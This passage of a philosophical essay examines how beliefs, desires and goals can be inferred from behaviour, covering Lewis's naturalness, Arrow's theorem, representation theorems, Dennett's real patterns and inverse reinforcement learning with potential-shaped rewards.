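| Naturalness | C | A | B |

A does better than B on two of the three constraints, B does better than C on two, and C does better than A on two. Going by majority therefore doesn't single out one interpretation, because whichever we choose, another does better on two of the three constraints.

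The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that majority voting is not the only method with this kind of problem. He considered rules that combine any set of rankings into one overall ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* gives several conditions we might want such a rule to meet. If every voter ranks A above B, the rule should too. No voter should be a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail. The overall order of A and B should depend only on how voters rank those two. Arrow showed that, except in very simple cases, no rule meets all his conditions.

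A points system, for example, fails the last condition. If first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0, then A, B and C all get 3 points. If naturalness had instead ranked A first, C second and B third, A would get 4 points and B would get 3. A would then beat B, even though each constraint still ranked those two in the same order as before.

According to Stockholm University's abstract for a seminar by Hattiangadi, each constraint, used alone, seems to leave bizarre interpretations that fit as well as the intended one.

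However, Arrow's theorem applies to rules that have to work for every possible set of rankings. It doesn't show that the constraints conflict in any particular case, or how often they do. When Mary orders mushroom soup, wanting soup, wanting mud and wanting kangaroo soup all explain her order equally well. Wanting soup is the most reasonable of the three, and it is about as natural as wanting mud and more natural than wanting kangaroo soup, so any sensible rule will choose it. Lewis could therefore say that Ruth's desires are indeterminate but Mary's are not. He expected everyday psychology to give few definite answers about unusual cases, since people rarely need them. How serious Hattiangadi's problem is depends on how often the constraints conflict in ordinary lives.

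### Putting fit first

Elliott replies that Hattiangadi uses the wrong constraints to rank interpretations. Charity depends only on the evidence Ruth has received, and rationalisation depends only on what she does. Neither depends on what she would do if her evidence were different, which is central to Lewis's later principles of fit. Suppose Ruth's husband checks the gate at weekends, but she would check it herself if he were away, and she would stop touching it if someone installed a light that showed when it was shut. Interpretation A then fits her better than B or C.

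On Elliott's reading, fit comes first and the principles of humanity mainly break ties. If fit always came first, it would be a dictator in Arrow's sense. A dictator is objectionable in an election because the result ignores other people's wishes. That objection doesn't apply to an interpreter who overrules charity, since charity is a principle and has no wishes to ignore.

This only partly solves the problem. If several interpretations fit equally well, Lewis's presumptions against odd basic desires, odd inductive biases and gerrymandered contents could rank them in a cycle, as Hattiangadi's voters did. Giving fit strict priority also means that the slightest improvement in fit outweighs any amount of absurdity. Elliott says only that humanity "primarily" breaks ties, which leaves room for exceptions, but to allow them we would need to know how much gain in reasonableness makes up for a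 given loss of fit.

### Scores instead of rankings

We could try to answer this by scoring the interpretations on each constraint instead of ranking them. We can learn from a ranking that A is more charitable than B, but not by how much. The scores below are invented, but they produce the same three rankings as before.

| Interpretation | Charity | Rationalisation | Naturalness | Total | Total if rationalisation counts three times |
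|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (checking the gate) | 9 | 4 | 5 | 18 | 26 |
| B (touching it on working days) | 5 | 9 | 2 | 16 | 34 |
| C (removing the charge) | 1 | 7 | 6 | 14 | 28 |

There is no longer a cycle, and A wins. But if we measure rationalisation in units a third of the size, every rationalisation score triples and B wins. So scores help only if something fixes how much a point on one scale is worth on another.

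Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, finds a similar cycle within naturalness. Suppose three interpretations of a language assign different properties to the words "rock", "tree" and "human". The first may assign more natural properties than the second to two of the three words, the second more natural properties than the third to two, and the third more natural properties than the first to two. If a property's naturalness depends on the length of its definition in fundamental terms, as Williams takes Lewis to hold, we can add up the lengths for each interpretation and choose the one with the lowest total. We can't do this if we know only that some properties are more natural than others.

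In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) list belief and desire, as Lewis understands them, among concepts that combine several dimensions. They point out that such dimensions may need different kinds of scale. We can say that one definition is twice as long as another, but perhaps only that one desire is more reasonable than another. Anna Khmelnitskaya proved that no rule for combining different kinds of scale can meet certain plausible conditions. Hedden and Nebel think her theorem relies on too restrictive a view of measurement, so it doesn't show that combining them is impossible. But they don't propose a formula for combining them.

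An interpreter can accept A without an exact formula if A scores highest on every reasonable weighting of the constraints. If the highest-scoring interpretation depends on the weighting, as it does with the scores in the table, she needs either more evidence about Ruth or a reason to prefer one weighting.

### What choices reveal

Some decision theorists hoped to use representation theorems to work out people's credences and utilities from their preferences, without weighing charity against anything else. Such a theorem assumes that a person's preferences meet certain conditions, called axioms. For example, if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she must prefer tea to water. The theorem shows that there are then credences P and utilities U for which she prefers one option to another exactly when it has higher expected utility. Some theorems also show that P is unique, and that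 U is unique apart from the choice of unit and zero point.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that these theorems are the best hope of showing that radical interpretation is possible, but aren't good enough. The theorem for Jeffrey's decision theory, which both Davidson and Lewis had in mind, usually allows many pairs of P and U. The woman's preferences about tomorrow's weather, which fitted both a mild dislike of rain and a dread of it, also fit a third interpretation, on which she loves the sun. The table gives her credence first, then her utility.

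| Tomorrow will be | Loves sun | Mildly dislikes rain | Dreads rain | Credence times utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 1/6, 6 | 1/3, 3 | 1/2, 2 | 1 |
| Cloudy | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 | 0 |
| Rainy | 1/2, −2 | 1/3, −3 | 1/6, −6 | −1 |

For each kind of weather, her credence times her utility is the same on all three interpretations. To find how much she wants "sunny or cloudy" to be true, we add the products for sun and cloud and divide by her credence in "sunny or cloudy". The result is 2, 1.5 or 1.2, depending on the interpretation, and always lies between her utilities for sun and cloud. The other combinations also keep their places in her ranking, so all her preferences about the weather stay the same. But she thinks rain is three times as likely as sun on the first interpretation, and sun three times as likely as rain on the last.

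In Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's example, Karla hopes for a successful career, and her preferences leave open whether she thinks snow is more likely in London or in Copenhagen. Interpretations can order her credences differently only if she wants one of the two possibilities more than the other. If she wants them equally, the ratio between her credences is the same on every interpretation. Naturalness doesn't help to choose between the interpretations in the table, since all of them are about sun, cloud and rain.

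Decision theorists can get a single answer by making stronger assumptions, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that an interpreter can't use them. Jeffrey's theory gives one answer if there is no limit to how good or bad outcomes can be for a person, but people's preferences may well have limits. The statistician Leonard Savage assumed that people have preferences about acts that would have the same result whatever happened. One such act might give Karla the same pleasant afternoon whether or not a meteorite had just killed everyone. She could never actually have this option, and she may have no preference about something she considers impossible.

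James Joyce proposed adding facts about which propositions a person is more confident of, but these are facts the interpreter is trying to discover. Richard Bradley included preferences between conditional statements. For example, a dinner guest might rather hear "If it's chicken, there will be white wine" than "If it's beef, there will be beer". If her host offered her chicken with white wine or beef with beer, she might choose the chicken just because she prefers it to beef, so her choice might not reveal which conditional she prefers.

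Elliott replies that Lewis never tried to derive beliefs and desires from preferences alone. Karl's choices can maximise expected utility without his preferences meeting all of a theorem's axioms, because some of those axioms exist only to make the proof work. Elliott also doubts that we can infer preferences from choices. Suppose Karl is cycling towards another cyclist in his lane. He would most like to change lanes. If he can't, he would rather carry on and let the other cyclist go round him than stop. To test this second preference, an observer might watch what he does when he can't change lanes. But when Karl discovers that he can't, he may conclude that the other cyclist can't either, and stop.

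This reply shows that Lewis's theory can do without the representation theorems, but not that the rest of the theory singles out one interpretation. In the weather case, the rainfall records the woman has seen may settle which interpretation is correct. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that the interpreter would first need to know how she understood the records and what she believed before she saw them. On Elliott's reading, the interpreter works out her experiences, beliefs and desires together, so none of them has to be known first. This avoids the circularity, but more than one combination of experiences, beliefs and desires could still satisfy the constraints.

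### When words refer to numbers

The problem so far has been that too many interpretations are acceptable. Williams's *Eligibility and Inscrutability* argues that appealing to naturalness could also leave us with a single interpretation that is badly wrong. His target is global descriptivism, the view that the correct interpretation of a language is the most natural one that makes people's whole theory of the world true.

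Naturalness excludes some bizarre interpretations of words. To interpret "Rome" as an area 100 miles south of Rome, an interpreter would have to describe Rome and then add the shift, which would make her interpretation longer than the ordinary one. But logicians can build an interpretation without starting from the ordinary one. Leon Henkin's method makes any consistent theory in a standard logical language true of some collection of objects, and if the collection is the right size, its members can be numbers. Williams gives the example of a tiny theory with only two claims, that something is a dog and that something is not. We can make both true by letting "dog" apply to 0 and not to 1.

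Suppose that everything people consider too obvious to question is consistent with there being only some finite number of things. We can then replace those things with numbers and list the numbers each word applies to. The list will be enormous, but it has a fixed length. The ordinary interpretation also has a length, because we measure how natural the property of being a dog is by the length of its definition in terms of fundamental physics.

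Suppose the numerical interpretation takes a million symbols to write out and the ordinary one takes 900,000. The ordinary one is then correct, because it is simpler. Now imagine a world just like ours except that quarks are made of smaller parts, with three such layers below them. If each layer adds 50,000 symbols to the ordinary interpretation, it takes 1,050,000 symbols in that world. The numerical interpretation still takes a million, because it doesn't involve quarks. "Dog" would therefore refer to numbers there, even though people pat dogs and use the word exactly as we do. Williams adds that we don't know whether our own world is like this, since nobody knows how the two lengths compare.

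For beliefs and desires, Weatherson's reply about Daniels and the beer is enough to rule out the numerical interpretation. A belief about numbers wouldn't explain why Daniels walks to the fridge, so the principles of fit exclude that interpretation without any measure of its simplicity.

The answer fails if beliefs are sentences in a language of thought and get their contents in the way global descriptivism says words get their meanings. An interpreter who considered only how to make those sentences true in the simplest way could conclude that Daniels was thinking about numbers. To avoid this, she would also have to consider what causes the sentences and what they make him do.

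The threat to words is harder to remove. Lewis's account of language, which he developed before he took up naturalness, relies on conventions about what people believe when they use a sentence. These conventions settle when a whole sentence is true, including in situations that never arise, so an interpretation must get the sentence's truth right in those situations as well as in the actual world. But Williams thinks it isn't obvious that this prevents a similar problem for individual words. In his 2011 paper, he suggests that conventions could instead connect sentences with more detailed beliefs, such as a belief about a particular square and the colour red. This would narrow what "square" and "red" could refer to, but we would then need to explain how those beliefs come to be about squares and red.

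### Patterns in behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepts that several interpretations of a person may remain even when we have all the evidence. He says we adopt the intentional stance when we predict what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. For example, someone playing chess against a computer can predict many of its moves by supposing that it wants to win and knows the rules, without knowing anything about its circuits.

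In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett discusses what makes it legitimate to ascribe beliefs and desires. He uses pictures made of ten rows of ninety dots, with alternating black and white squares and some dots in the wrong colour. Listing such a picture dot by dot takes 900 entries. If only nine dots are wrong, it is much shorter to describe the squares and list the nine exceptions. If about half the dots are wrong at random, mentioning the squares doesn't shorten the description. For Dennett, a pattern is real if the data can be described more briefly than by a complete list.

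Two observers may find different patterns in the same data and treat different parts of it as exceptions. Suppose two people try to predict whether Tom will go to the pub each Saturday. One thinks he wants to see his friends, and the other thinks he wants to watch football. Here is what happens over ten Saturdays.

| At the pub | Saturdays | Times Tom goes | Predicted if he wants company | Predicted if he wants football |
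|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends and a match | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Friends but no match | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A match but no friends | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each observer is right on eight Saturdays out of ten, but they make opposite predictions on four of the ten. Saying that Tom wants company and football about equally wouldn't tell us on which of those four Saturdays he will go. More evidence would probably help with a real Tom, but Dennett claims that rival interpretations could in principle remain however much evidence we had, with no deeper fact to make one correct. The choice between them would then depend on the interpreter's purposes. Tom's friend may prefer the interpretation that is more often right about when to save him a seat, and the landlady the one that is more often right about match days.

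This indeterminacy goes further than Davidson's comparison with temperature scales suggests, because using Celsius rather than Fahrenheit never leads to different predictions. But an interpreter can still be wrong on Dennett's view. If she says Tom wants to be alone on Saturdays, she will make bad predictions, whatever her purposes. For someone like Lewis, who thinks desires are inner causes, what happens in Tom's brain might settle whether he wants company or football. Dennett can reply that we would still have to interpret the brain state, and that more than one interpretation might work.

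The best argument for accepting some indeterminacy is that we rarely need the facts that would remove it. Everyone who interprets Tom well agrees that he wants to go to the pub when his friends are there and a match is on. We can treat this as a fact about what he wants, and say that it is indeterminate whether he goes mainly for the company. Lewis also accepted some indeterminacy, for example in the confused desires of a compulsive thief. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson allow it only where the person's own attitudes are indeterminate, but they assume there is normally a fact about which of two things someone thinks more likely. This assumption is plausible for sun and rain, but less so for remote possibilities the person has never considered.

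### How much indeterminacy matters

How much indeterminacy we can accept depends on why we want to know someone's goals. If we only want to predict what Tom will do when his friends are at the pub and a match is on, it makes no difference whether he goes for the company or the football. But suppose the pub stops showing matches and his friends keep going there. Tom has lost what he wanted if he went for the football, but not if he went for the company. If there is no fact about which interpretation is right, there is also no fact about whether the change was bad for him by his own standards.

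We also need to know how strongly people want things when we compare one person with another. Suppose you have one umbrella and two friends, and you want to give it to whoever minds the rain more. Knowing that both prefer sun to cloud and cloud to rain won't help you. If one friend's preferences fit a mild dislike of rain as well as dread, and nothing else about her favours either interpretation, learning more about her won't settle the question.

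## Whether naturalness assumes a metaphysics of natural kinds

Someone who believes in natural properties can say that an alien that wants its wet leaves stacked in fours wherever it is wants the same thing in each place, because all stacks of four really resemble one another. But this answer assumes that some things resemble one another regardless of how anyone classifies them, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

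### What Lewis has to assume

Lewis uses the word "property" for any class of things, however miscellaneous. One property belongs to your left shoe, the Moon and nothing else. Two new pennies therefore share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many, and so do a penny and a cathedral. To say the pennies are more alike, we have to give some properties a special status. Lewis gives that status to natural properties, which also matter to what things can cause.

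Lewis considered several accounts of what makes a property perfectly natural. One draws on the philosopher David Armstrong's theory of universals, which are entities that can be wholly present in many things at once. If there is a universal for a certain electric charge, two particles with that charge literally have something in common. Armstrong thought there are only as many universals as we need to explain real resemblances and causal powers, so there is none for being grue or for being owned by Fred. On this account, a property is perfectly natural if all and only the things that have it share a single universal.

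A philosopher who rejects universals could explain naturalness in terms of resemblance, but resemblance between pairs isn't enough. Consider a red wooden cube, a red metal ball and a blue wooden ball. Any two of them share a colour, a material or a shape, but all three share none of these. Lewis therefore suggests a more complicated relation, in which a whole group of things resemble one another and don't likewise resemble any member of a second group. The remaining option is to accept, without further explanation, that some classes are perfectly natural and others less so. Lewis found no decisive reason to prefer any of these accounts.

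So Lewis's theory of content requires only that some ways of classifying things be objectively better than others. It doesn't require universals, or that all tigers, or all bowls of soup, share a hidden essence.

### Measuring naturalness

Few properties are perfectly natural, and a desire for soup is a desire for something less natural, so Lewis also needs degrees of naturalness. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) ranks silver things above metal things, metal things above green things, and green things above grue things. Even grue things rank far above most classes, which are miscellaneous. He suggests that a property is less natural the longer the chain of definitions connecting it to the perfectly natural ones.

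Drobňák (2017), in *Epistemological Naturalness*, takes a simplified example from Theodore Sider, in which there is a hydrogen atom if an electron orbits a proton. Defining being human in the same way would require describing human beings in terms of properties such as mass, charge and spin. Drobňák calls this a Sisyphean task given present knowledge, but says philosophers generally think it possible in theory.

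The length of a definition depends on the words we start with, as Goodman's example of grue shows. A thing is "bleen" if it is blue and someone examines it before noon, or if it is green and no one does.

| Property | Definition starting from "green" and "blue" | Definition starting from "grue" and "bleen" |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | Grue if examined before noon, otherwise bleen |
| Grue | Green if examined before noon, otherwise blue | Grue |

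Someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" would find green more complicated than grue. So we can't judge which property is more natural by counting the symbols in its definition until something settles which words to start with. For Lewis, the starting words are those that name the perfectly natural properties. Williams adds that we would have to restrict the logical words too, since otherwise we could shorten a long definition by inventing a single new connective for it.

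### Just more theory

Lewis used naturalness to answer an argument of Putnam's. Suppose a detective uses the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever did certain things, or whoever comes closest to having done them. The new name gets its reference from words that already refer to things. Putnam's argument, as Lewis presents it, starts from global descriptivism, the view that all our words get their reference in this way at once.

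But almost anything could then make our theory of the world true. Suppose some people's whole theory is that there are dragons, that all dragons breathe fire, and that not everything is a dragon, and suppose their world contains only a spoon and a candle. If "dragon" and "breathes fire" both apply to the spoon and nothing else, the whole theory is true. Since this works for any consistent theory in a large enough world, a theory that passed every test could hardly ever be false, which Lewis finds incredible. If desires got their contents in the same way, they would be absurdly easy to satisfy, since these people could fulfil a desire to have a dragon by picking up the spoon.

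We might try to exclude the spoon by requiring words to refer to the things that cause people to use them. Putnam answers that this requirement is just more theory. It adds one more claim to make true, and we can reinterpret "refer" and "cause" as freely as "dragon" to do so. Lewis replies that an interpretation has to conform to the constraint itself, not just make a statement of the constraint true. Similarly, if a building site requires visitors to wear helmets, a bareheaded visitor doesn't comply by using "helmet" to mean hair.

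A sceptic can ask how the words in Lewis's reply came to refer to anything in particular, and can then ask the same about any answer. Lewis accepts that nobody can win an argument under these rules, but losing it wouldn't show that he was wrong. If a constraint determines what words refer to, it also determines what the words we use to state it refer to. He thinks the challenge seems powerful because we are tempted to suppose that we make a theory of reference true by deciding to speak in a certain way. Any constraint would then depend on something we say or think, which we would have to interpret first.

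Lewis's reply would also protect constraints other than naturalness. Davidson could use it to defend his view that the simplest beliefs are about what causes them, and Williams to defend his appeal to reasons. Lewis considered a causal constraint but thought that causal theories of reference fail in too many cases. Where they succeed, he preferred to say that speakers associate a word with a description such as "whatever causes us to use this word". That description really is more theory, so he looked for his constraint in the things that words refer to.

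Putnam called Lewis's privileged classes "spooky" and thought they conflicted with physicalism. Lewis answered that physicalists need them. Physicists claim to have discovered that properties such as mass and charge are special, and someone who thinks all classifications are equally good has to explain what they discovered. This is a good reason to believe in perfectly natural properties, but it doesn't show that the things people care about rank high in naturalness when the ranking starts from physics.

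### The satisfied user

Suppose Omar works on a telephone help desk. He listens patiently, checks that his advice has worked and rings back the next day. We would say that he wants the user to be satisfied. A definition of "the user is satisfied" in terms of physics would be enormous. Lewis says that all people in pain have in common only that each is in some state that fills the role of pain, and presumably not the same state in every case. If satisfaction is similar, its definition must cover every physical state that could fill its role in any user.

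On a rival interpretation, Omar cares only about what he does and perceives. He wants to give careful advice and hear grateful voices, and it makes no difference to him whether anyone is really satisfied. The arithmetic of Lewis's swap argument allows this interpretation. We can group together the worlds in which Omar would do and perceive the same things, and give each world the average utility of its group. He then makes the same choices as before.

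Nobody has written out either definition, but the second might well be shorter, because that goal involves only the movements of one man's body and the light and sound that reach it. If so, choosing the goal with the shorter definition would mean interpreting Omar as not caring about users at all.

Lewis noticed a milder version of this problem. People had words for sticks, cats and stars long before they had words for the properties of quarks, although those are more natural. He explained that the correct interpretation is the one that does best overall, and naturalness is only one of the things that count. That doesn't help with Omar, because both interpretations fit his behaviour equally well. An interpreter could say that it is more reasonable to care about people than about one's own impressions of them. But she would then be using reasonableness to overrule naturalness, which Lewis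 introduced to help her choose.

There may be no definitions to compare. Azzouni (2017) reports in *Reference Magnetism* that Williams later wrote that he had no idea what a microphysical definition of shoes or string would be, and saw no reason to believe such definitions are possible. If Williams is right, length of definition can't rank Omar's possible goals.

### Kinds above physics

We could avoid these long definitions by treating some properties from biology or psychology as perfectly natural. User satisfaction might then be only a step or two from a perfectly natural property. Williams considers this repair for his own problem, in which extra layers of particles below the quarks make the definition of "dog" so long that the word refers to numbers. If some large-scale properties were perfectly natural, definitions could start from them, and the layers below would make no difference.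 Jonathan Schaffer has argued for universals at these higher levels on other grounds: resemblance, causation and laws among ordinary things.

Williams thinks this repair has a large drawback, because we would have to add basic properties to the world, beyond those of physics, to solve what looks like a local problem about meaning. He also cites work by Elizabeth Barnes on vagueness. No exact moment seems to separate a satisfied user from one who is not quite satisfied. If satisfaction were a basic feature of the world, then the world itself would apparently be vague, not only our words for it. Philosophers dispute whether that makes sense.

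Richard Boyd, whom Weatherson mentions in his discussion of epistemic naturalness, offers an account that assumes less metaphysics. On this account, some features regularly occur together because something in nature keeps them together. An animal with a tiger's stripes usually has a tiger's teeth and hunts like a tiger. Similarly, satisfied users tend to stop ringing, renew their contracts and recommend the product. If the grateful voices on Omar's telephone came from a recording, none of this would follow. The account could therefore make satisfaction a more natural thing to care about than grateful voices, while assuming only facts about causes and regularities.

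However, it only works if we already have a suitable stock of features. For example, one feature could be having stripes if examined before noon and a spout otherwise, and another could be having fangs if examined before noon and a handle otherwise. These occur together very reliably, in tigers examined before noon and in teapots not examined before noon. We would need some reason to leave such features out.

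Different sciences group the same things differently. Schwarz points out that some of our words may pick out chemical kinds and others biological, physical or sociological ones. A whale belongs with herrings if we group animals by where they live, and with bats if we group them by descent. If both groupings are natural, we can't tell from naturalness alone which one a person has in mind.

### Why the most natural one?

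Even if we could rank every property by naturalness, we would need a reason to use the ranking. Suppose several ways of assigning meanings to individual words give every sentence the same truth conditions. We could adopt Lewis's rule that the correct one assigns the most natural meanings. Schwarz asks why we shouldn't choose the second most natural, or the least natural, instead. Each of these rules would reduce the indeterminacy, so the fact that Lewis's rule does so is no reason to prefer it.

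Williams finds an answer in Lewis's account of laws of nature. We could extend a complete theory of physics by adding a law about what atoms would do if they travelled faster than light. No atom ever does, so both theories fit everything that happens, but the extended one is less simple. Lewis therefore counts the original as correct. But we could make any theory look simple by inventing a word for it. If "F" means "is such that the extended theory is true", that theory shrinks to "Something is F". To prevent this, Lewis requires us to state theories in terms of perfectly natural properties before we compare their simplicity.

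We can judge theories of meaning by the same standard. If one theory pairs "green" with green and another pairs it with grue, the second takes longer to state in terms of perfectly natural properties. The second is therefore less simple, so if it fits what people say no better than the first, it is not the correct theory. This answers Schwarz's question. We prefer the most natural meanings because we prefer the simplest theory, as we do in physics. This makes facts about meaning as objective as facts about laws, provided there is nothing more to a fact about meaning than its place in the best theory.

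The answer depends on a disputed view of simplicity. Azzouni objects that the length of a theory has little to do with how scientists judge which of two theories is simpler. Williams himself notices the odd result that a theory of meaning gets worse as the things people talk about turn out to have more complicated parts. Applying his argument to desires would also require treating the interpretation of a person as a theory of this kind.

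Sider emphasises explanation instead. He says natural properties "carve nature at its joints" and thinks we explain things better when we describe them in terms of those properties. Azzouni notes that Sider is interested in the role of reference in explanation. An interpreter who took Daniels's belief about the beer to be about some jumble of unrelated objects would explain his walk to the fridge badly. On this approach, content is objective to the extent that some explanations really are better than others, regardless of which ones we find illuminating.

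People sometimes care about collections of things that have very little in common. A woman may collect one stamp from every country her grandmother visited, and her desire for those stamps explains well why she goes to auctions. So a good explanation of what someone does requires the right connection between the person and what she wants, but what she wants needn't be natural.

Azzouni doubts that structure in the world can help people refer to things they have no access to. The ancient Greeks could not refer to ultraviolet light, although it was all around them, because they had no way to detect it. This counts against the view that naturalness is enough for reference. It is less damaging to Lewis, who also requires that the beliefs we ascribe to people fit what they say and do, because nothing the Greeks said or did would have fitted beliefs about ultraviolet light.

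### Gold and the borders of Europe

David Chalmers's *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality* argues that when naturalness affects what a word refers to, this is mostly because of how thinkers use their concepts. "Gold" refers to a chemical element, rather than a group that also includes fool's gold, partly because the element is more natural. But people who learn that fool's gold is a different substance judge for themselves that it isn't gold. They treat "gold" as a word for something natural. They treat "mass" the same way, "weight" less so and "Canberra" hardly at all. Naturalness seems to matter to what these words refer to in the same order.

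If naturalness affected reference independently of people's attitudes, even their most careful judgements about what a word refers to might be wrong. For example, we take Europe to have very irregular borders. A rectangular region would be simpler, so "Europe" might refer to a rectangle, and nearly everybody would be wrong about where Europe ends. Chalmers thinks there is little reason to accept this view, because our evidence that naturalness matters to reference comes from people's judgements about cases like gold.

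Schwarz explains "fish" similarly. On a familiar story, people once called whales fish, and scientists discovered that they were wrong. Schwarz doubts the story, but says that if it is true, people must have used "fish" to mean something like "member of the most natural class that contains these examples" and left it to scientists to find out whether whales belonged. Nobody uses "bachelor" like this, so we couldn't discover that an unmarried man isn't a bachelor because he lacks some hidden feature that typical bachelors share.

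The same approach works for many desires. Suppose two prospectors, Ana and Ben, each bring home a lump of fool's gold. When a chemist tells them what it is, Ana throws hers away, but Ben puts his on a shelf because he likes shiny yellow stones. Gold is equally natural for both of them, but their responses show that Ana wanted that element and Ben did not. This still leaves desires largely objective, since what each of them wants depends on their attitudes and on the stones rather than on the interpreter. It also allows for desires like Ben's, which aren't for anything especially natural.

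This approach is incomplete, because "natural" is a word we have to interpret too. If Ana's preference for natural kinds is just part of her theory of gold, Putnam can reinterpret it along with everything else. Chalmers agrees that something outside people's theories must help to determine what they are thinking about. Naturalness might do this for the word "natural" alone, while people's own descriptions determine what their other words mean. He finds that odd, and prefers to rely on the role a concept plays in reasoning and, for a few basic concepts, on conscious experience. He leaves a small independent role for naturalness where people's dispositions don't settle what they mean or are irrational. For example, the naturalness of addition may partly explain why someone who accepts that 65 and 78 make 5 still means addition.

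### Vanilla essence

Weatherson measures epistemic naturalness by how little evidence people need to believe something rationally. He still thinks Lewis's metaphysical measure, length of definition, usually gives the right answer about ordinary predicates, so we can use it as a shortcut.

Drobňák objects that the two measures need not agree. Vanillin and ethylvanillin are different compounds that both taste of vanilla. If our evidence is how things taste, the most natural meaning for "vanilla essence" covers both. If our evidence is chemical analysis, a meaning that covers only one seems more natural. The difference matters to a chemist, but not to someone baking a cheesecake. So before we can say how much evidence a belief requires, we have to say what sort of evidence counts, and Weatherson doesn't say how to measure evidence.

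Evolution might reconcile the two measures, if our ancestors survived because they grouped things by natural kind. Drobňák replies that this theory of knowledge faces its own objections, and that people's needs sometimes diverge from natural kinds anyway. For example, a baker has no reason to distinguish two substances that make the same cake.

The objectivity of epistemic naturalness depends on where the standards of evidence come from. If evidence supports the same conclusions for every possible thinker, epistemic naturalness is as objective as Lewis's naturalness, but we have to accept objective facts about rationality. If the standards depend on clusters of features in nature, different properties may be natural in different worlds. If they depend on how human beings generalise, which Weatherson also allows, different properties could be natural for a creature that generalised differently.

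None of these versions directly determines what Omar wants. They concern how much evidence he needs to believe that a user is satisfied, but he can want a user to be satisfied without such evidence. To get from beliefs to desires, an interpreter could assume that people use the same groupings for both. The jeweller expects unexamined emeralds to be green, so when she wants a stone of a certain colour, she probably has green in mind and not grue. This is plausible for colours, where the strange desire would involve a strange grouping. It doesn't help with Omar, because he has an ordinary concept of satisfaction on both interpretations, and the question is whether he cares about satisfaction.

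### Groupings that belong to a mind

Goodman thought "green" is better suited to prediction than "grue" because people have long used it to make predictions. If they had used "grue" instead, "grue" would have been the better word. On this view, an interpreter still has a reason to ascribe to the jeweller a desire for green stones, but the reason comes from human habits and not from any privileged grouping in nature.

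Eli Hirsch defends a related view about the word "exist", which Drobňák discusses. Two people might agree about where every particle is and still disagree about whether a shoe and a sparrow together make up a further object. Hirsch thinks they may be using "exist" in different ways, neither of which is privileged. If that is right, a man who wants as few objects as possible in his room has a definite goal only relative to some way of counting objects.

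Lewis thinks that anyone who says our theories create the resemblances between things has no answer to Putnam's argument, because we would have to interpret those theories before the resemblances could help us interpret anything. But this may not rule out the subjective kinds of naturalness that Schwarz wants to keep open, because what a creature finds similar needn't depend on its theories. Suppose a pigeon that has learned to peck at a green light for food pecks almost as often at a bluish-green light and hardly ever at a red one. We can describe these movements without ascribing any beliefs to the pigeon, and they are evidence of which lights it treats as alike. Which lights it treats as alike is an objective fact about the pigeon, although another species might treat the same lights differently.

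An interpreter could study the alien's responses in the same way and use its groupings instead of ours. But she can't observe how it responds to stacks of leaves it will never encounter, so for those she would have to look inside it. If nothing in its nervous system depends on whether a stack is within reach, she has some reason not to ascribe a desire for fours within reach and fives beyond it.

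To reach this conclusion, the interpreter has to say that the alien's nerves do the same thing each time it makes a stack. Someone with grue-like words for nerve cells could deny that. So even if we take our standard of similarity from the alien's own mind, we still need some privileged groupings to describe the alien. But these could be the ones physicists and biologists already use for nerve cells, and they needn't include soup, satisfied users or stacks of four leaves.

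## Inferring a machine's goals from its behaviour

Nobody could show the alien every possible stack of leaves. A program in a simulated world is much easier to study, because researchers can put it in any situation they like and record everything it does. In some cases they can also prove exactly which goals fit the record.

Many of these proofs come from inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each thing that can happen, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program is given behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They hoped solving it would help machines learn skills from experts and help scientists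 discover which rewards explain the behaviour of natural systems.

A machine could also learn a skill by copying an expert. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a program that learns to turn right at a particular intersection. That won't help it in another town, but knowing what the expert cares about might. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer this from the expert's behaviour, but the same work describes the problem as inherently ill-posed, because several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

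The simplest example is a reward of zero for everything. No action is then better than any other, so whatever the agent does is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that this reward is always a possible solution. An observer has to record what the agent does to write down the trivial utility function from the first section, but can assign the zero reward without observing anything. Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the observed behaviour is clearly better than the alternatives. This criterion excludes the zero reward, but the trivial function meets it very well unless we limit what the reward can depend on.

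### Rewards that differ only in bookkeeping

Some reward functions look quite different but never lead to different choices. Given one reward function R₁, we can produce another by a method called potential shaping:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the agent's current state, a is its action and s′ is the state it reaches. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state, as long as it assigns 0 to states where the task ends.

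Suppose a robot carries a parcel from a depot through a park to a customer. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 for the park and 0 everywhere else.

| Move | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to park | 0 | 9 |
| Park to customer | 10 | 0 |
| Park back to depot | 0 | −10 |
| Waits in park | 0 | −1 |

Under the original reward, the robot seems to want to deliver the parcel. Under the other, it seems to like entering the park and hate leaving it, except to see the customer. But the delivery totals 9 under both, because the original reward of 10 comes one step later and counts for only 0.9 × 10. Going to the park and straight back totals 0 under both. Every route from the depot has the same total under both rewards, and this would still be true if we moved the customer or closed a road.

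This case is closer to Davidson's comparison with Celsius and Fahrenheit than most of the earlier examples. If the robot wants the highest total reward, the two reward functions describe the same goal, and they imply different goals only if we treat each step's reward as something the robot wants for its own sake.

We can choose between these rewards by adding an assumption. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the reward is unique if we know a way of behaving whose expected reward is 0 in every state. If we know that waiting has a reward of 0 everywhere, we can reject the shaped reward, because it gives waiting in the park a reward of -1. But we can't learn from the robot's choices that waiting has a reward of 0.

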